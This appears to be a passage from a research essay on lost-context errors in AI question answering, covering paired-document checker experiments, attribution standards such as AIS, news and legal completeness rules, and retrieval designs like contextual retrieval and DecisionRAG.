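The test may be easier than real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labeled the previews, and the researchers kept only those on which both models agreed. Human reviewers confirmed more than 94% of the labels, but the filter removed many doubtful cases. The researchers also tested only open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better.

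Models have more difficulty when they don't have the full evidence. In *RCMN* (2026), models that received a claim and a limited description of its context could often infer how readers would interpret the claim and what its author intended. They were much less reliable at identifying how the claim misled, particularly when it did so through omitted information or displaced context.

### An experiment with passages and whole documents

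Each of these tests covers part of the problem. Feng and colleagues compared verdicts with and without context, but only in mathematics. Huang and colleagues compared abstracts with complete papers, but their labels don't identify the errors that context causes. The models that judged news previews always had the full articles too, so the results don't show how much the article changed their verdicts.

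A more direct experiment would use pairs of documents that contain the same passage and differ in only one sentence outside it. Both documents would be paired with the same answer, which the passage entails. In the misleading version, the differing sentence would remove the passage's support for the answer, while a similar sentence in the same place in the harmless version would leave that support intact. The Tern manual provides an example for each of its four sources of error.

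| Source of error | Sentence in the misleading version | Sentence in the harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Section 1 is obsolete. | Section 5 is obsolete. |
| Quotation | A customer's staff handbook contained the following advice, which nobody should follow. | A customer's staff handbook contained the following advice, which everybody should follow. |
| Condition | The next instruction is only for computers whose disk a technician has just replaced. | The next instruction is for all computers, even those whose disk a technician has just replaced. |
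| Scope | From here on, this manual describes the Business edition only. | From here on, this manual describes every edition. |

Every checker would judge each answer twice, once with only the passage and once with the whole document. Two rates would summarise its verdicts:

missed errors M = misleading cases approved ÷ all misleading cases

false alarms F = harmless cases rejected ÷ all harmless cases

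The two versions look identical to a checker that sees only the passage. If it always gives the same verdict on the same text and approves a share *a* of the passages, then M = a and F = 1 − a, so M + F = 1. Making the checker stricter lowers M but raises F by the same amount. If the checker sees the whole document, M + F can fall to 0, and how far it falls below 1 measures how much the checker has gained from the context.

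Suppose a checker that sees only the passages approves 95% of both the misleading and the harmless cases, so it misses 95% of the errors and raises false alarms in 5% of the harmless cases. Given the whole documents, it misses 40% of the errors and raises false alarms in 10% of the harmless cases. The sum of the two rates falls from 100% to 50%. Reporting only the missed errors would hide the extra false alarms and make a checker that rejected everything look perfect.

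With 100 pairs for each source of error, the margin of error for each rate would be at most about ten percentage points (at 95% confidence). A checker would have to give 1,200 verdicts, 400 on the passages and 800 on the documents. Researchers should report results for the four sources separately, because a checker might handle conditions well but miss every withdrawal.

They could then vary the distance between the passage and the changed sentence, from the line before to a hundred pages away. They could also compare the short obsolescence notice with the full one, to see whether checkers catch rebutting text but miss undercutting text. Finally, they could add the missing limit to the answer. A good checker should approve "The Business edition of Tern encrypts every copy" and not penalise the extra detail.

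To avoid averaging bias, annotators should judge each claim separately and mark the sentence that decides the verdict. Checkers should also have to identify that sentence, so that a rejection for the wrong reason doesn't count as a success.

Inserted sentences may be easier to notice than real corrections, which authors often word less clearly. Researchers could test this with a second set of documents that contain real withdrawals and limits, although few of these would have a naturally occurring harmless counterpart. Half-truths would need a separate study, because annotators can't tell from the document alone what readers will conclude. For the drug trial, researchers would have to show some people the single sentence and others the full report, then ask both groups whether the drug works.

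## What a grounding standard that considers the whole document would require

AI researchers, journalists and lawyers have written standards for judging whether an extract or an answer misrepresents its source. Some cover lost context, and the legal ones also limit how much context a fair extract must include.

### Attributable to Identified Sources

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021) sets out a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which other researchers have since extended and automated. A human rater first reads the answer with the user's question and decides whether its meaning is clear. If it is, the rater sees the source document and decides whether it supports everything in the answer. The answer passes if the rater could accurately put "according to the document" in front of it.

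An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported detail. If the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, an answer of "late 1904" is not attributable. The instructions also include a rule from the ethics handbook of NPR, an American public broadcaster, that journalists should consider "whether the source would agree with the interpretation". The people who wrote Tern's manual would not agree that everyone with error 12 should erase the disk, so a rater who had the whole manual should reject that answer.

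The instructions don't guarantee that the rater has the whole manual, though. Raters judge the text on the screen, and in some of the examples this "document" is a single sentence. In one, the user asks where the Hero golf challenge is taking place, and the source is a sentence about an unnamed event in the Bahamas. Raters should flag such an item as underspecified instead of guessing. This helps only when they can see that something is missing. A rater who saw only section 8 of the Tern manual would have no reason to flag "Tern encrypts every copy".

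For captions written from tables, the raters also received the page title, the section title and any text from that section. Raters can therefore use AIS to judge an answer against a whole document, but only if the tester gives them the document.

The 2025 paper *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* takes a narrower approach. It describes attribution to a whole document as "not useful for humans", and its researchers instead checked whether each sentence of the context supported the answer. One sentence is easier for a reader to check than two hundred pages, but the sentence that best supports an answer may be one that its writer withdrew elsewhere in the document.

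AIS also doesn't apply to commands, which make up much of a typical manual. A tester would have to turn "Erase the disk" into a statement, and the wording matters. "Erasing the disk clears error 12" may be true on any computer, while "Anyone with error 12 should erase the disk" is bad advice for most users.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately tell raters to ignore whether the source is trustworthy and whether the answer is relevant. They describe checking a text against a known source as necessary but not sufficient for quality. Developers could reasonably argue that faithfulness should stay this narrow and that a separate score should cover completeness. An engineer could not tell from a combined score whether the model invented something or left something out.

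Separate scores make sense, but most lost-context errors don't belong under completeness. The answer about the Recover menu has no support, because the authors withdrew the only sentence that supported it. The password advice has no support either, because the authors never gave it. Only half-truths, such as the sentence about the drug trial, are completeness errors. A tester who wants a narrow score for agreement with the passage can keep it, but should call it passage-level support.

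### What the news toolkit adds

Under the EBU's toolkit for AI assistants, a good answer includes all the context it needs to be "informative and not misleading". Omitting a detail or viewpoint counts as an error if it makes the answer inaccurate or misleading. The same applies to misrepresenting how much weight opposing opinions carry. Answers should also convey how certain a claim is.

Other criteria in the toolkit cover the speaker, the date and the scope of a claim:

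- Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it.
- In June 2025, Copilot wrote that two stranded astronauts were expected back in February.
- Perplexity gave Vladimir Putin 25 years as president, although he spent four of them as prime minister. The journalist who graded the answer suspected that a source's summary of his 25 years in power had misled the assistant.

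The toolkit's standard is wider than document-level support because a journalist can fault an answer for omitting a fact that the cited article never mentioned. That is reasonable for a news service, but a checker that has only the document can't do it. The toolkit also lets the journalist decide which omissions are material, a question on which legal rules offer more guidance.

### Three legal models

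In American securities law, Rule 10b-5(b) (*Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, eCFR) prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits half-truths, which are statements that omit a material fact and are therefore misleading "in the light of the circumstances under which they were made".

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether this covers silence. A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids, including a fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for shipping fuel, effective in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 the company announced that contracted storage had fallen, partly because the market for that oil was declining, and its share price dropped 41%. An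 investor sued, arguing that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the risk.

The Court held unanimously that an investor suing under Rule 10b-5(b) must identify a statement that the omission made misleading, even if the defendant broke a duty to disclose. It called complete silence a "pure omission", unless the circumstances give the silence a special meaning. Half-truths "state the truth only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information". In the opinion's example, quoted by SCOTUSblog, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents only that he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he says nothing about it.

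This distinction partly answers the objection that completeness has no natural limit. An evaluator can start with what the answer states and ask what context would keep those statements from misleading readers. An answer about Tern's encryption should mention the Business edition but can omit the password advice.

Under the rule of completeness in Federal Rule of Evidence 106, if one party introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that the court hear the rest immediately, along with any separate statement that fairness requires. For example, if a prosecutor introduces only "The murder weapon was mine" from a confession, the defendant can add the rest of the sentence, that he had sold it months earlier (Bouck, 2025).

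The advisory committee's note to *Fed. R. Evid. 106* gives two reasons for the rule: words taken out of context can mislead, and correcting that impression later in the trial may not be enough. Similarly, an answer should state the condition on erasing a disk next to the instruction, because a user who has to click a link to find the condition may erase the disk before reading it.

Rule 106 also has a limit. Temple Law School's *Rule 106* quotes *United States v. Burreson* (1981), in which the trial judge considered a whole transcript and added the parts needed to put the government's excerpt in context. The judge refused to admit a further portion that the defendants wanted, partly because it was irrelevant.

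Question-answering systems usually don't check for what an answer leaves out, as an opposing lawyer would at a trial. Developers could add this check by running a second search for text that counts against the answer. In the study of scientific citations, a two-sided search like this gave the best results on one collection but not on a second.

Consumer-protection law judges a message by its effect on the audience. The FTC (1983), the US Federal Trade Commission, explains in a policy statement that it treats a claim or an omission as deceptive under three conditions:

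- It is likely to mislead consumers. The agency doesn't have to show that it actually misled anyone.
- The consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

The agency considers the net impression of an advertisement, or "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Claim decomposition checks each claim separately and ignores the overall impression. The agency also warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Routine disclaimers may not help either. According to the agency's later notice in the *Federal Register* (2016), any necessary qualification must be prominent and unambiguous.

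The FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing information would benefit consumers. Nor does it hold advertisers responsible for every misunderstanding, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But it presumes that claims or omissions are material if they significantly involve health or safety, and it considers the audience. A cancer specialist who reads that seventy per cent of patients improved on a drug may ask how the placebo group did, but a patient may not, so including that result matters more in an answer for patients.

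### A working test

These standards suggest a test for lost context. An answer passes if nothing else in the document would lead a careful reader to withdraw or materially qualify it.

A qualification is material if it would probably change what the user concludes or does. "Other part" can refer to several sentences that matter only in combination. The careful reader has read the whole document and considers what the user will conclude from seeing only the answer.

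This test has to supplement passage-level support rather than replace it. If a system invented the claim that Tern keeps its copies for ninety days, no section of the manual would contradict or limit the claim, but it would still fail because no passage supports it.

Careful readers will sometimes disagree. When Rashkin and colleagues compared crowd workers with experts, most disagreements involved vague evidence or vague answers, and the experts tended to be stricter. Five narrower checks would make the judgement more consistent.

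| Check | Question | What the system must keep with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Do the authors present the passage as current and meant seriously, or as a draft, an example or satire? | Headings, version, and labels such as "draft" |
| Speaker | Whose words or opinions are these? | The speaker's name and the sentence that introduces the quotation |
| Conditions | In which cases does the passage apply? | Nearby conditions, exceptions and the headings of lists |
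| Scope | Which people, places, dates or products does it cover? | Title, edition, scope clauses, and the units and years of tables |
| Later revision | Has a later text withdrawn, corrected or limited it? | Dates, section numbers and cross-references |

The answer "To clear error 12, erase the disk and run a full restore" comes from section 5 of the Tern manual. The checks give the following results:

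- Status: pass. Section 5 has no label that marks it as a draft or an example.
- Speaker: pass. The quotation from the customer's handbook ends with section 3.
- Conditions: fail. Section 4 limits the instruction to computers whose disk a technician has just replaced.
- Scope: pass. The clause about the Business edition applies only from section 7 onwards.
- Later revision: pass. The notice in section 6 withdraws section 1 and nothing else.

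To pass an answer on these checks, a system must find each notice and work out what it covers. For example, a system that attached the clause in section 7 to every passage would wrongly limit the advice on error 12 to the Business edition.

The corrected answer has to include the condition and cite section 4 as well as section 5.

Half-truths can pass all five checks. The sentence about the drug trial is current, comes from the report's authors, describes the right patients and has never been revised. It still fails the working test, because a careful reader would add the placebo result. An evaluator must therefore also ask what the user is likely to conclude.

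A stricter standard can produce more hedging and refusals. In the minimum-wage experiment, some models stopped giving correct answers when researchers told them to use only applicable evidence. A developer could also satisfy a careless checker by adding "Exceptions may apply" to every answer, but that wouldn't help someone with error 12, who needs to know which exception applies.

Requiring evidence for each qualification can discourage unnecessary ones. A checker that asks for a qualification should identify the sentence in the document that makes it necessary. If it can't, the answer should stand as written. Testers should also count how often the checker rejects sound answers, so that it can't score well by rejecting everything.

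### Keeping context with a passage

A search system can apply these checks only if it keeps the relevant information when it splits a document into passages. There is stronger evidence that keeping this information helps the system find passages than that it prevents misleading answers.

Contextual retrieval, a method from Anthropic, puts a short note in front of each chunk of a document before indexing it. A language model receives the whole document and the chunk, then writes the note to explain where the chunk fits. For a chunk about 3% revenue growth, the note would identify the company and the quarter. In Anthropic's tests, using the notes in both embedding and keyword search reduced the share of relevant chunks missing from the top 20 results from 5.7% to 2.9%.

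That result shows that the notes help a search engine find passages, but not that they prevent lost-context errors. A note written to improve search may omit a later page's retraction of the passage. Developers could explicitly request that each note include the passage's status, speaker, conditions, scope and revisions, and then pass the note to the model that writes the answer. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

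Adding too much context can also cause problems. In Gunjal and Durrett's test with constructed evidence, a loosely worded rewriting prompt added details that changed 13.4% of all claims from supported to unsupported. A more restrictive prompt reduced this to 3.9%. The researchers reviewed the affected claims and judged that 72.5% of those from the loose prompt and 43.8% of those from the restrictive prompt contained more than they needed. The experiment tested claims, not notes on chunks, but it suggests that a note should include only what changes how a reader would understand the passage.

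Wan, Jünger and colleagues (2026), in *Retriever-Free Retrieval*, use the structure of a collection to find passages. Their system, DecisionRAG, relies on a decision model, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. The search has four steps:

1. Arrange the collection as a tree, for example with products at the top, then pages, then passages.
2. Show the model the question and the candidates at one level together, and have it estimate the probability that each is worth exploring.
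3. Keep the best candidates, open them and repeat the process at the next level.
4. Rank the passages that remain.

The system ranked a correct passage first more often than embedding search with a large re-ranking model did, by 13.8 percentage points on dialogues about US government documents and 17.4 points on questions about Wikipedia. Retrieval took 0.7 to 1.8 seconds and cost 0.2 to 2.3 cents per question. A language model that wrote out its decisions at every step was about as accurate but 34 to 145 times slower.

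Two features of this design could help with lost context. The path to a passage, such as its product and page title, often shows its scope, and a developer could pass that path to the answering model. The decision model also receives competing passages together. On its own, "Section 1 is obsolete" looks irrelevant to a question about deleted files, but a model given section 1 alongside it could recognise the connection. Judging passages together improved the ranking on the government dialogues by 7.7 points.

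However, the tests measure whether the system finds the evidence for an answer, but not whether it also finds text that limits that answer. In the government dialogues, only one passage counts as correct for each question, so a system gets no credit for finding an exception elsewhere. The British policy questions with conditional answers, another of the four test collections, would be more suitable because a question can require up to 22 paragraphs.

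DecisionRAG also never returns to a branch that it has discarded for a question. It therefore misses a scope clause on a page that looked irrelevant, although adding passages from an ordinary search can recover some discarded evidence. Since the model can judge many questions in one pass, developers could also have it judge whether each candidate might withdraw or limit the passages already found. Wan and colleagues did not test this.

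The experiments on outdated text suggest that explicit labels work better than dates for indicating status and later revision. But gaps in a record of replacements can mislead an LLM judge, so a system should distinguish "no revision found" from "nobody has checked".

The repair notice for the software flaw ranked 420th in the search results. Linking passages to their corrections should solve this problem, because a system that stored the link with the original report could retrieve the notice no matter how little it resembled the question. The system also has to show the link to the user. Westlaw's AI tool apparently dropped citations to overruled cases while still using their text.

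Storing conditions and scope doesn't ensure that a model will apply them. Scores on the policy questions stayed low even when a model listed the conditions first, and the models in the minimum-wage experiment often accepted text that stated the wrong scope. No experiment seems to have tested whether keeping the speaker's name prevents a model from presenting a quotation as the document's own advice.

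### The cost of reading everything

Reading a whole manual for every question uses a lot of tokens. At about 400 tokens a page, a 200-page manual has 80,000 tokens, so answering 1,000 questions this way would mean reading 80 million. A system could instead read the manual once to record its notices and scope clauses, then read five 800-token chunks per question. That would take about 4.1 million tokens, roughly a twentieth as many, though the notes would take up some extra space and the system would have to reread the manual whenever it changed.

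Finding a passage in a very large collection need not take long either. Wan and colleagues estimate the search time for N passages as:

T(N) ≈ t × ⌈log_b N⌉

Here t is the time for one request (about 0.2 seconds), b is the number of branches at each point in the tree, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 branches, a billion passages require five levels, or about one second. This assumes a balanced tree and enough computers to judge all the candidates at a level at once. The total computation still rises with the number of candidates judged.

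A developer could reserve the full reading for answers that might cause serious harm. The FTC's presumption about health and safety is a reasonable starting point, and instructions that delete data should also get the full reading. Someone who asks for the name of a menu can usually recover from a wrong answer.

### Where a document ends

If "the whole document" means one file, the working test would miss relevant text kept elsewhere. A manual may be a website of several hundred pages, where a rule on one page can govern all the others. A contract may depend on terms in a separate document. A publisher may announce a correction without changing the original text.

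Rule 106 includes "any other statement" that fairness requires, and a court can decide what is fair in each case. An automatic system needs a definition of the whole document in advance. For a product manual, the definition could include all pages of the same version, any text those pages incorporate by reference, and the publisher's later notices about them.

This boundary would be too narrow for legal research. A legal tool also has to check the later history of the cases its cited case relies on, as the answer about abortion law that cited *Reynolds* showed.

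Evaluators should state which boundary they used. Otherwise, one evaluator could approve that answer after reading *Reynolds* alone and another could reject it because of a later decision, so their scores would not be comparable.
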